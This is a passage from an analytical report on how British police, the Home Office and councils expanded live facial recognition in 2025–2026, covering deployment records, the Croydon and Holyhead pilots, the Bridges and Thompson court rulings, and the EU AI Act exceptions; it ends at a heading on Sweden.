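Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a pilot by the British Transport Police, who police the railways, scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced no correct alerts and one false one. The same number of faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts at the Met's rate, and about 80 at Greater Manchester's rate with its shorter watchlists. That gap is too large to be chance, so either the system missed nearly everyone it should have matched, or the watchlist contained very few people who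 use those stations. Big Brother Watch calls the trial a failure. If the cause was a short watchlist, the failure came from a narrow limit on who could be listed, and the obvious way for police to improve the figures would be to lengthen the list.

### What the registers leave out

A deployment register can't include the people the system failed to recognise. Mansfield found that the system detected 79% of volunteers at a threshold of 0.64. If that held on London's streets, the roughly 2,860 alerts in 2026 that the Met did not record as false would imply that the system missed about 760 people on its watchlists. The true number is probably higher, because police photographs are often older and worse than those of volunteers. The published figures therefore omit the people missed at 0.64, although they would have shown the extra false alerts from a lower threshold.

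The registers also give the length of each watchlist but not who is on it or why. Garbett cites figures obtained by the journalism unit Liberty Investigates showing that the Met's lists included an average of 105 people under 18, and that police lists have included children as young as 12. Similar counts for every category would show how many of the 18,000 are wanted for violence, wanted for theft or only subject to conditions. The Met could publish these counts without identifying anyone.

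Police records list only deployments that went ahead, so the public cannot tell whether a superintendent refused a request or approved a smaller area than officers had asked for. A register with 295 approvals could reflect either careful scrutiny that turned down hundreds of weak proposals or no scrutiny at all. The annual national reports in the EU should at least show refusals.

The Met's entries have become more precise about location. Byline Times reported criticism in 2023 that they were vague, but the 2026 entries often name the shop or station the van stood outside. Staff apparently type them in without much checking, though. The entry for Bromley on 29 September 2026 lists seven alerts and four arrests, but none of the alerts is marked true or false. The entry for Catford on 10 September lists 13 alerts, but 13 true ones and one false. Mistakes like these hardly affect the totals,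 but they matter for the count of false alerts, which is only 17 in nine months.

The records also omit costs. In answer to a freedom of information request, the Metropolitan Police said that it does not collate them because deployments form part of wider operations. It has also refused to tell Garbett how many officers take part, and no business case for the technology ever went to the mayor's office. The Met nevertheless claims in the annual report that the cameras allow it to make more arrests with the same resources. That may well be true, since officers would struggle to pick out ten wanted people a day from a crowd of 16,000, but checking it would require the number of officer-hours, which the force has not published.

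The registers contain no crime data. In 2026 the Met took its cameras to North End in Croydon 30 times and made 238 arrests there, so any effect on local crime should be visible. Comparing crime before and after the deployments would not show whether the cameras caused a change. Under the Met's policy, a hotspot is a place where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Crime in places chosen at a peak often falls afterwards whether or not police do anything. The Met would have to compare these streets with similar hotspots where it did not use cameras, and it has enough of both to do so.

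## New purposes, places and devices in Britain

The Met first used live facial recognition without a van on North End, the Croydon shopping street where it made 238 arrests between January and mid-October 2026. Since 2025, police forces, a government department and some councils have gone beyond using marked vans to find wanted suspects in several ways. None of these steps needed a vote in Parliament. Policies determine what is allowed, and a policy may already have permitted a step or its owner may have rewritten it first.

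### Fixed cameras in Croydon and on Oxford Street

In October 2025 the Met put cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of North End. Its van cameras worked only while officers sat in the vehicle. According to *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, published by the IET, a professional body for engineers, officers could monitor the new cameras remotely, and the force switched them on only when a team was in the street.

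The force did not need a new rule for this, because its September 2024 policy allows deployments at crime hotspots with any type of camera. But the change removed some practical limits. Someone has to drive a van to the site, park it and staff it, and passers-by can see it, while a camera on a lamp post is always there and looks much like ordinary CCTV.

The pilot ran until March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that its 24 operations scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests and one false alert. That is one arrest per 2,700 faces, slightly better than the Met's 2026 average of one per 3,100. The Met then kept the cameras as part of its regular deployments. Big Brother Watch had predicted this in February in its response to the government's consultation, citing the pilot as an example of police trying a technology and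 then keeping it.

Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, reported in October that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street, in the West End, in December. Police had already used vans for this there for years, so the change is from mobile to permanent equipment.

### The 10.5% fall in Croydon's crime

The Met reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower during the pilot than in the same six months a year earlier. The Home Office repeated the figure in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) and also reported a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal changes, but not for other differences between the two years.

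The Met says it made one arrest every 35 minutes, so the cameras ran for about 100 hours to produce 173 arrests, or 2.3% of the six months. If the cameras prevented every offence while they were on, crime would have fallen by 2.3% if offences happened at an even rate, and by less than 5% if they came at twice the usual rate during those hours. Any larger fall would have to come from offenders staying away between operations, or from arrests that took persistent offenders off the street. The arrests may have had that effect, because more than 60% of the people arrested, over 100 people, had offended in Croydon, and holding a few prolific shoplifters could make a visible difference to one high street. The Met could check this by publishing how many of them stayed in custody and for how long.

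The Met probably used facial recognition in the earlier period too. It chose Croydon partly because it had already used the technology there, so the comparison may largely be between fixed cameras and vans. This could just as easily understate a real benefit as exaggerate it.

A sound estimate of the pilot's effect also has to subtract the change in crime in similar areas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Croydon recorded 2,000 offences in the earlier period and 1,790 in the later one, a fall of 10.5%. If crime in similar town centres fell by 7%, Croydon would have had about 1,860 offences without the pilot, and the cameras might account for 70 of the 210 fewer offences. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 60, so six months of data from one town centre could not establish whether the cameras reduced crime.

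Fixed cameras make a better test fairly easy. The Met could put the same number of officers in several town centres every week and switch the cameras on in randomly chosen weeks. Keeping the number constant matters because each operation brings a police team into the street, which may deter thieves on its own. The force would also need to count crime in the surrounding streets, in case offenders moved there, and publish its method of analysis beforehand.

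The Cambridge study of crime in Essex found no noticeable effect, according to Big Brother Watch. This does not refute the claim of a 10.5% fall in Croydon, because a van that visits a town for a few hours is a weaker intervention than repeated operations in one street. But it does make the claim harder to accept on the Met's comparison alone.

### Sex offenders at Carnival

The Met first used live facial recognition at Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, but by August 2026 the people officers used it to find had changed. According to the Home Office, officers stopped 86 registered sex offenders there in 2026 and arrested seven, compared with 30 stops and three breaches in 2025. The number of stops nearly tripled, while the share that found a breach was 10% in 2025 and 8% in 2026.

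People on the register must keep the police informed of details such as their address, and some are under court orders that restrict what they do. They need not be wanted for anything. The Met's policy probably covers them as people who pose a risk of harm to others, so the force did not have to change the policy's wording. But the purpose had shifted from finding people to arrest towards supervising people at liberty.

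Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* describes a case that strongly supports the police. A live camera picked out David Cheneler, a 73-year-old registered sex offender, while he was alone with a six-year-old girl. He had served nine years for 21 offences against children, and a court jailed him for two more years. An officer on patrol would probably not have recognised him.

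It is less clear that a carnival is a good place for such checks. Police already know where registered offenders live and can visit them without scanning a crowd. A camera helps when the breach is being in a particular place or with a particular person, as in Cheneler's case. The Home Office figures do not show how many of the seven arrests were for breaches of that kind and how many were for failing to register a detail that a home visit would also have revealed.

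The same policy allows the Met to scan crowds at major public events as protective security. The Met uses this permission for football, and Crow's Nest listed a deployment at Chelsea against Tottenham on 24 October 2026. The wording would probably also cover a large march, and the policy has no separate category that would make police justify scanning a demonstration differently from scanning a match. Big Brother Watch wants the law to stop deployments at protests.

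### From a ferry port to Manchester city centre

The written limits changed the most at Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in the country. Its first rules, the Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025), date from October 2025. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* (2025) describes a time-limited trial to detect people returning to Britain in breach of a deportation order. The trial began in November at Holyhead, the Welsh port that receives most ferry passengers from Ireland. Harkness (2026) notes in *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that it led to three arrests in nine days.

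The Home Office held a second trial there in February 2026 and issued new rules, *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, which still confined the cameras to "a specified UK port or ports". Officers could use them to look for people in breach of a deportation order and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. In *Immigration Enforcement live facial recognition legal mandate* (2025), the Home Office called the technology "a precision tactic". It relied on powers that it read into the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before such software existed.

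Version 2.3 followed on 8 October 2026. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), a compilation of official documents and reactions to them, records that this version extended the policy to administrative enforcement, meaning action against people who have broken immigration rules but are not being prosecuted. The extension also changes which data protection law applies. The strict-necessity test for police use of biometric data is in the part of the Data Protection Act on criminal law enforcement, but administrative cases fall under the general regime, which has its own conditions for sensitive data. Officers must still give a specific justification, restrict the watchlist and make every enforcement decision themselves.

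The Home Office also considered using the cameras in more places. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported on 5 November that these included transport hubs and public events. Harkness adds that the targets would include people who had overstayed a visa. She writes that the Home Office had removed the relevant documents from its website by that day. It published a new policy on 18 November.

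A week later, on 25 and 26 November, Immigration Enforcement and Greater Manchester Police ran a joint operation in Piccadilly Gardens, a square in central Manchester. The fullest account is *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) by Right to Remain, a migrants' rights charity whose staff watched the operation and intervened in stops. They counted two police vans, 10 to 15 police officers and 8 to 10 immigration officers. Signs beside the vans still told passers-by that the cameras were looking for people attempting to enter the UK in breach of a deportation order, although the square was many miles from the nearest border.

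On the first day the observers saw several police stops and some arrests, but no immigration arrests. Some of the people stopped were on bail or on licence from prison, and none of those was breaking their conditions. Officers responding to one alert stopped the wrong person before they found someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. A register of false alerts would not include that mistake, because the alert itself may have been correct. The charity opposes the operation and saw only part of it, so its account is better evidence of what happened in particular stops than of how typical they were. Its estimate that the cameras scanned faces at least 50 metres away is weaker still, because it is partly based on where officers stopped people, and officers may have followed people before stopping them.

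Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch objects to the policy's purpose, saying that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is fundamentally different from looking for criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in the Home Office's records could lead officers to stop people who are lawfully resident, and points to earlier errors in its electronic visas. The London trials support her concern. Two of their eight verified matches were of people whose reason for being listed no longer applied, and a more accurate camera would still have matched them.

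The port trials provide little evidence about looking for overstayers among the shoppers and commuters of a large city, because they involved a small list of people at a place those people were likely to pass. The Home Office could still argue that deportation orders and visa limits mean little unless they are enforced, and that the cameras proved able to find people at Holyhead.

### Face matching on officers' phones

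The Met began a six-month trial of operator-initiated facial recognition in November 2026, with 100 officers using their phones to identify people on the spot, according to the campaign group Privacy International (2026). The force describes it as a proof of concept involving a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles.

The public learned of the plan in February, when Mayor Sadiq Khan confirmed it after persistent questions from Garbett, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The programme had a budget of about £763,000 for around 100 devices. Hackney Citizen's *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms* (2026) reported that the Met still said on its website that it did not use the tool. This was true because the trial had not started, but readers would not have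 known that the force had decided to run one.

Khan argues that the phones let officers check a person's identity in the street instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station, Computer Weekly reports. This is less intrusive for someone who would otherwise spend hours in custody. A phone also scans only the person in front of the officer, while a live camera scans everyone who passes. Big Brother Watch worries that officers will use the phones at protests, on the roads and during searches to identify people they do not suspect of any crime.

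The trial could show which of these happens more often, but only if the Met records, for each search, why the officer wanted the person's identity, whether there were grounds for arrest and what happened next. If most searches replace an arrest, Khan is right, but if most involve people who would otherwise have walked away unidentified, the phones have created a new kind of police check. A count of successful identifications would not distinguish the two.

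The people an officer can identify with a phone also depend on the database it searches. Liberty Investigates reports that the Home Office and police are building a national system, the Strategic Facial Matcher, which can search custody images and immigration records, among others. The government has also considered giving police access to passport and driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update. Custody images mainly allow an officer to identify people whom police have arrested before, but passport photographs could extend this to most adults without any change to the phone.

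Other forces are also moving towards facial recognition apps. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* cites documents in which West Yorkshire Police expected to have the technology in 2026, though the force said it had set no date.

### From two police forces to town councils

During the first trials, the Met and South Wales Police were the main users of live facial recognition. By February 2026 ten forces owned the equipment and used it regularly, according to Big Brother Watch. Most of the 43 local forces in England and Wales still had no equipment of their own, although some borrow it.

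Government money is speeding this up. In January 2026 ministers promised to increase the number of vans fivefold, and the Home Office said in November that £11 million would triple the number available to forces. The two increases may be measured from different dates. Both times, the department was paying for vans before a specific law governed them.

Some councils now use the technology without the police. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reported in August that Preston and North Tyneside were each operating more than 100 facial recognition cameras, which scan people in real time as they move through public places. Preston said its purposes were deterring and detecting crime, anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression. Anti-social behaviour includes much that is not a crime. The College of Policing's guidance on watchlists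 and authorisation is for police forces, so these cameras fall outside the rules that critics of the police already consider too loose.

### Announced and popular, or rewritten as needed

The table shows how each step scores on the five ways an exemption can widen. The starting point for the Met is its September 2024 policy, and for Immigration Enforcement it is the rules for ports.

| Step | What allowed it | What widened | How |
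|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras, Croydon, October 2025 | Met policy of 2024 | Devices | Practice, within the existing wording |
| Sex offender checks, Carnival, 2025 and 2026 | Met policy of 2024, probably the risk-of-harm category | Purposes | Practice, within the existing wording |
| Deportation order checks, Holyhead, November 2025 | New Home Office policy | Agencies and purposes, compared with police use | New policy |
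| Civil immigration cases and city centres, October to November 2026 | Version 2.3 and the policy of 18 November | Purposes, people and places | Rewritten policy |
| Face matching on phones, November 2026 | Met decision to run a trial | Devices and people | New trial |
| Live use by about eight more forces | Each force's own policy | Agencies | New policies and government money |
| Council cameras, by August 2026 | Councils' own decisions, under general law | Agencies and purposes | Outside police policy |

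Ministers and police chiefs argue that they took these steps openly and with public support. The Met publicised the Croydon pilot, and the Home Office announced the Holyhead trial and published a policy before the Manchester operation. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood calls the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Met Commissioner Mark Rowley as arguing that policing will fail unless police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, cites surveys in which four in five Londoners supported police use of innovative technology, including these cameras.

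The claim of openness holds for Croydon and Holyhead, but the mayor disclosed the phones only under questioning, and journalists uncovered the council cameras. The claim of popularity holds for the uses most people have in mind, but a person who wants cameras to catch rapists does not necessarily support scanning a city centre for visa overstayers. The Met's survey question, as Chiswick describes it, covered innovative technology in general.

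The Home Office changed its policy on immigration before it deployed live facial recognition for that purpose, and the Met hardly needed to change its policy because its categories were broad from the start. Critics say that the authorities rewrite their policies to fit what they are already doing, but a better criticism is that neither policy prevented new uses. Nine months after the Home Office published its port limit of February 2026, immigration officers were working beside camera vans in Manchester.

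In a letter accompanying the consultation, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a Home Office minister wrote that police could use the technology under existing law but that use "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific framework. The Home Office announced the national expansion in January 2026, while the consultation was still open. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the timing "especially egregious". The government set out its planned law in November, after the new immigration policy and the funding for the vans.

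Some limits did not change. Officers still have to decide whether to act on an alert, and at Croydon the system still deleted the faces of people who did not match. In the new immigration policy, the Home Office kept the ban on enforcement action based solely on an alert. These limits on procedure prevent few arrests. Limits on purpose, people and place exclude people whom officers could otherwise find, and at Holyhead they kept arrests from the cameras to three in nine days. Plans that a policy stopped before anyone announced them would not appear in public records, so the list of steps overstates how easily limits are loosened, by an unknown amount.

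## What British courts decided

Parliament did not vote on any of these steps, but judges have twice ruled on whether police rules for live facial recognition are good enough to count as law. South Wales Police lost in 2020 and the Met won in 2026. The cases differed mainly in what the police had written down. Dan Squires led for the claimants in both and made much the same argument, that the rules left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras or whom to look for.

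### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police with support from the campaign group Liberty. On 21 December 2017 the force used a facial recognition van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8 am to 4 pm. Its three watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, which was practically everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests.

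On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to an arena hosting a defence trade exhibition, and Bridges joined a protest outside. At earlier exhibitions, protesters had caused damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The system raised one alert, which correctly identified a woman convicted of making a false bomb report the year before. Officers told the event's commander and took no further action.

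Bridges could not prove that the cameras had scanned him, and South Wales Police could not check, because the system deletes every face that does not match its watchlist. The force accepted his account so that the case could go ahead. Deleting the data protects passers-by but also removes the evidence they would need to complain, so a less cooperative force might have ended the case by disputing his account.

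The main legal issue was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary, which includes being proportionate. A court considers proportionality only after the interference has passed the first test.

In September 2019 two High Court judges, sitting as the Divisional Court, ruled for the police. They accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the system deletes the data almost at once. But they thought the Data Protection Act, the government's code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own documents together put enough limits on the police. They also found both deployments proportionate, because the cameras ran openly, for a limited time and in search of particular people, and nobody was wrongly arrested.

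The Court of Appeal reversed that result on 11 August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, upholding three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal.

| Ground | Divisional Court, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules were too loose to count as law | Police won | Bridges won |
| The two deployments were disproportionate | Police won | Police won |
| The data protection impact assessment was defective | Police won | Bridges won |
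| The force's policy document on sensitive data was inadequate | Judges left it undecided | Police won |
| The force breached its equality duty | Police won | Bridges won |

### When a police policy counts as law

Under what lawyers call the quality-of-law test, a rule is "in accordance with the law" only if it is published and understandable, and people can foresee broadly when the authorities will use it. It fails if its scope depends in practice on the will of the officials who apply it. Parliament need not have passed the rule, and a police force's published local policy can count.

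More intrusive police powers require more precise rules. The Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition between ordinary police photography and the storage of DNA and fingerprints in intrusiveness. The technology was new and automated, used data that the law treats as sensitive, and scanned large numbers of people in whom the police had no interest.

The judges found two gaps in the South Wales rules, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". One of the force's documents allowed a watchlist to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another document left that category out, so it was unclear which list applied. On location, the force could point only to a sentence about its past deployments at events ranging from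 concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, and that sentence did not limit future deployments.

The judges considered the immediate deletion of non-matching faces crucial and wanted the rules to require it. The Met's 2024 policy provides for immediate, automatic deletion.

The courts went no further in saying how narrow the rules should be. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, cited an EU Court of Justice ruling on the storage of phone and internet records, which required prior review by a court or an independent body. The Court of Appeal replied that the ruling was mainly about proportionality and concerned covert surveillance. British police therefore did not have to seek the outside authorisation that the AI Act now requires for live use.

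In one passage the judges suggested a tighter limit. They expected the location would "often, perhaps always" depend on whether police had reason to believe that people on the watchlist would be there. As a binding rule, this would have prevented most hotspot deployments that use a London-wide list. But the judges were only describing how police would probably choose locations, and six years later the High Court did not treat the remark as binding.

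### Bias and the data protection assessment

The equality ruling required more of the police than the ruling on wording did. British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which means finding out how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes. Bridges had to show only that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, not that it was.

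South Wales Police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false. About 98% of the people in each group were white, so the officer concluded that there was no bias. The Court of Appeal rejected this because he did not know the ethnicity of the people who had walked past without an alert. He could not have known it, since the system had deleted their faces. Measuring bias requires sending people whose ethnicity is known past the cameras, as Mansfield's team later did.

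The officer's own figures for women and men also deserved more attention. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. This difference was a reason to test the software, though it does not prove bias either, because fewer wanted women may have passed the cameras and many of the false alerts involved two watchlist faces with unusually generic features.

NEC, which made the software, would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the supplier. They also rejected the argument that having an officer check every alert was enough, because people misidentify faces too. Calling the programme a trial did not lower the standard. The judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather this information before or during a trial.

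The data protection ruling followed from the ruling on wording. The force had assumed in its impact assessment that its use of the cameras did not breach Article 8, so it had not assessed the risks created by officers' wide discretion.

### Why the proportionality argument failed

Squires argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not only on Bridges. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in its first 50 or so deployments. The Court of Appeal answered that the effect was negligible for Bridges and equally so for others in his position, and that many negligible effects do not add up to a serious one.

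This is the weakest part of the judgment if the objection to live facial recognition is that it subjects everyone in a street to an identity check, because the harm then comes from the scale. The judges also had a narrower, more persuasive reason, which was that Bridges had complained about what police did to him on two particular days. The judges accepted that a challenge to a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, might require a court to weigh the effect on everyone it covers. The argument from scale therefore remained available to anyone who challenged a policy as a whole.

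### What changed in South Wales

The judges declared that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully on the two days and in its continuing use of live facial recognition. Both sides agreed that a declaration was enough, and the court did not order the force to stop. The force suspended live deployments after the ruling, but it was running the cameras in Cardiff again by the summer of 2022, when Mansfield's team tested them there, so the pause lasted about two years at most. The pandemic also contributed to the gap, because it had emptied the stadiums and concert halls where the force usually deployed the cameras.

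To resume using live facial recognition lawfully, the force needed written criteria for watchlists and locations, a new impact assessment and evidence about bias. The College of Policing's national guidance now sets out who may be on a watchlist. The categories are clearer than in the old rules, but the exceptions mean they are not especially narrow.

The ruling's most useful effect was probably on testing. In 2020 South Wales Police had never independently checked its software for bias. Within two years its cameras were part of the National Physical Laboratory's study, which gave the public its first detailed figures on how error rates differ by ethnicity and change with the threshold.

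Lawyers disagreed about how much Bridges had won. Tomlinson's *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (2020) called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called it a narrow victory, and this description has proved more accurate.

### The stop at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson was on a London street in February 2024 when the Met's system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for breach of bail. Officers let Thompson go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

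Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. Carlo said she had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the Met had announced it would use the cameras there. The claimants first challenged the policy in force on the day of the stop. In June the Met asked for time to review it, and accepted that parts were unclear and might make its approach look more permissive than intended. It replaced the policy on 11 September 2024. The claimants then withdrew their challenge to the old policy, and the Met paid Thompson a settlement.

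The Met had decided to review its policy before the lawsuit, though the suit may have speeded up the new policy. Holgate and Farbey record that the force made this decision on 14 March, three weeks after the stop and ten weeks before the claim. In July 2024, while the case was under way, the force also raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then 0.64. From 1 January to 10 September that year, 2.1% of its alerts were false. From then until the end of December, none of its 453 alerts were false. No court ordered the higher threshold, and it probably spared passers-by more wrongful stops than the new policy's wording did.

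The amended claim concerned only the new policy. No court has decided whether Thompson's stop was lawful, or whether the rules the Met used during its first four years of routine deployment were lawful.

### Why the claim failed

Squires focused on crime hotspots, areas 300 to 500 metres across that rank in the top quarter locally for crime or growth in crime. Officers may use crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality" to judge whether a place qualifies. Squires argued that the last phrase was so subjective that an officer could choose almost any busy place.

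Holgate and Farbey disagreed. They read "operational experience" as the specialist knowledge of the force as a whole, applied to the specific question of whether the area is in the top quarter. They contrasted this with a stop-and-search power that the European Court of Human Rights had condemned, which officers could use on no more than a hunch.

Their reading makes the phrase less arbitrary but not easy to check. Whether an area is in the top quarter is a statistical question, but the policy's "and/or" wording lets officers answer it from experience alone. The method the Met describes is much stricter than the policy requires. It divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scores each one on the number of offences over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they happened.

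The other main argument was that nothing connected the people on the list with the place, so someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on the list for a deployment in the north-east. The judges found a closer link than Squires had acknowledged. For a hotspot list, officers may include ordinary suspects only if the local command is looking for them and their suspected offence is of a type common in that hotspot. Many people under court orders must also fit those offence types.

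The Met accepted that there was no such link for people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, or offenders whom police and other agencies supervise jointly to protect the public. The judges thought this acceptable because a passer-by loses no more privacy if the list contains extra names. That is true of the scan itself, but the exception covers most arrests, since people wanted by the courts made up more than half of those in the Met's annual report.

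The judges also relied on the written proportionality assessment that an authorising officer must complete before every deployment. Squires said the assessment merely required officers to obey the law. Holgate and Farbey replied that it gives practical guidance on sensitive places such as clinics and schools, on protests, and on whether a less intrusive method would work. Under that guidance, a deployment is also less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. On this point the Met's policy requires more of its officers than the Court of Appeal required of South Wales Police.

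The judges thought it significant that Squires had not named any missing safeguard. In the Cardiff case he had proposed several, including requiring reasonable suspicion that wanted people would be at the location and limiting the watchlist to serious criminals, but the courts had not considered either of these necessary.

### How much of London the policy covers

The claimants tried to show that the hotspot rule was hardly a limit. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, calculated that 47% of the Met's area could lie within a hotspot and another 38% could count as an access route to one, 85% in total. The Met replied that he had included rivers, private gardens and buildings. Using its own model, it estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London and that it could actually use cameras in 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads and paths and got 62%.

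Much of the gap between 47% and 25% may come from the policy's wording. An area qualifies if either its crime rate or the rise in its crime is in the top quarter. Hotspots would cover 25% of London if the two measures always picked the same places, about 44% (25% + 25% − 6.25%) if they were unrelated, and 50% if they never overlapped. Utley's 47% fits the policy as written, and the Met's 25% fits a single ranking.

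The Met's 7.6% is also a share of London's total area, including rivers and back gardens, while Utley's 62% is a share of its streets. A pedestrian who wants to know how likely a street is to qualify needs a share of streets.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports because he had examined one part of the policy in isolation, his field was healthcare, and he had not studied footfall, although the claimants' argument was about busy places. The Met showed that footfall did not determine which places qualified as hotspots. Its cameras detected 97 faces a minute at one hotspot, the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, and nine a minute at another in Thornton Heath, while the area around Tate Modern did not qualify.

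The more important reason was that the judges saw "no inherent link" between how much area a policy covers and whether it is lawful. A policy covering a few streets could fail the test while one covering most of London passes. Choosing the top quarter instead of the top tenth was a policy decision, which the claimants had not challenged.

### What the court was not asked

Holgate and Farbey left these questions open:

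| Question | Why they did not decide it |
|---|---|
| Are the Met's deployments proportionate? | The claimants did not raise it |
| Has the Met met its equality duty? | The claimants did not raise it |
| May police scan crowds at football matches and other major events? | The claimants did not object to this |
| Does the Met use one watchlist across London? | The claim was not prepared on this point, which concerns practice |
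| Are fixed cameras, such as those in Croydon, lawful? | The judges declined to speculate about future use |
| Is live facial recognition good policing? | This is not a question for judicial review |

The judges accepted that watchlists of identical length were hard to explain as coincidence, but said this could be relevant only to how the Met applied its policy. The policy says that ordinary suspects on a hotspot list must be people the local command is seeking. The lists for Ilford and Harrow were almost the same length, which suggests that either locally sought suspects are a tiny part of the list or the Met was not keeping to that limit. A legal claim about particular deployments could have made the force explain which was true.

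The judges also excluded most of Carlo's evidence, largely because it was opinion or concerned police practice. She had described an officer near London Bridge who called covering one's face "suspicious activity", as officers had done in the first trials. Nobody challenged the part of the new policy that says officers must not stop someone automatically after an alert, but that the "general expectation" is that they will approach the person once they have checked the match. In 2019, Fussey and Murray had criticised a presumption to intervene, and the Met's policy now includes a version of it.

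William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, argues on the legal blog Inforrm that the claimants missed an opportunity by bringing a surprisingly narrow challenge, and that the equality duty in particular deserved more than their faint argument about ethnic minority areas. The record supports him. The claimants did not dispute the Met's statement that the National Physical Laboratory had found no significant differences by race, so the court had no occasion to examine the significant imbalance at lower thresholds or the fact that eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. An equality claim might still have failed, because the duty requires a force to investigate bias and the Met had commissioned a test.

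### Clear rules or narrow rules?

The courts forced the police to write clear rules. South Wales Police had no criteria for choosing locations before 2020, and the Information Commissioner's Office (2020) welcomed the Court of Appeal's ruling as a useful step towards a clear legal framework. The Met's 2024 policy makes clear who can be put on a watchlist and where cameras can be used, which the Cardiff documents did not. But the effect was slow. The Met used its earlier policy for four years after the judgment, until a wrongful stop, its own review and a lawsuit came within a few months of each other.

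The Met won the 2026 case on the wording of its policy. The judges said expressly that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, and their reasoning did not depend on whether the cameras make London safer. Met Commissioner Mark Rowley nevertheless called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*.

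Neither court required the rules to be narrow. South Wales Police's watchlists typically held 400 to 800 people, and its contract capped them at 2,000. The Met's lists averaged 15,537 in the first eight months of its new policy. The Met still won, while South Wales Police lost, because the Met had set out its categories. A policy that allowed cameras in every London street, to look for anyone wanted for any offence, might be clear enough to pass the quality-of-law test, since it would leave officers little to decide.

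A rule's breadth still matters when it comes from vagueness, as it did with the "other persons" category in Cardiff. Otherwise, whether a rule goes too far depends on whether it is proportionate. Two of the main cases that the British judges discussed concerned stored DNA and fingerprints, and a police database of protesters. In both, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the claimants on proportionality without deciding whether the rules were clear enough. It took a similar approach in its later ruling against Russia over facial recognition.

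No court has yet applied that test to the Met's policy. The outcome of a challenge would be uncertain. Judges could again call the effect on each passer-by negligible, and the Met could point to about 1,500 arrests in nine and a half months. But the claimants could use facts the 2026 court set aside, including the share of London's streets covered, the single watchlist and the number of people scanned. The Met would have to show why it could not make its arrests with fewer scans.

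Thompson intends to appeal, and on 30 April Big Brother Watch was seeking donations towards the costs (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). No decision on the appeal appears to have followed. An appeal would normally be confined to the arguments already made, so even if Thompson won, the Met would probably have to tighten its rules on location but not show that scanning the crowd was proportionate.

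## How EU countries have used the exceptions

British judges let the police decide how broad their rules should be, but EU countries cannot allow more live use than the AI Act's three exceptions permit. Sweden and Italy have passed laws that use much of what the exceptions allow. Sweden's took effect on 1 July 2026 and Italy's on 30 September 2026. The German state of Hesse had changed its police law before the Act's ban began. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* placed Sweden among a growing number of European states allowing this, but no official total appears to be public. Governments must notify the European Commission of such a law within 30 days of adopting it, so the Commission could publish a total.

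### Sweden: one permit for one person

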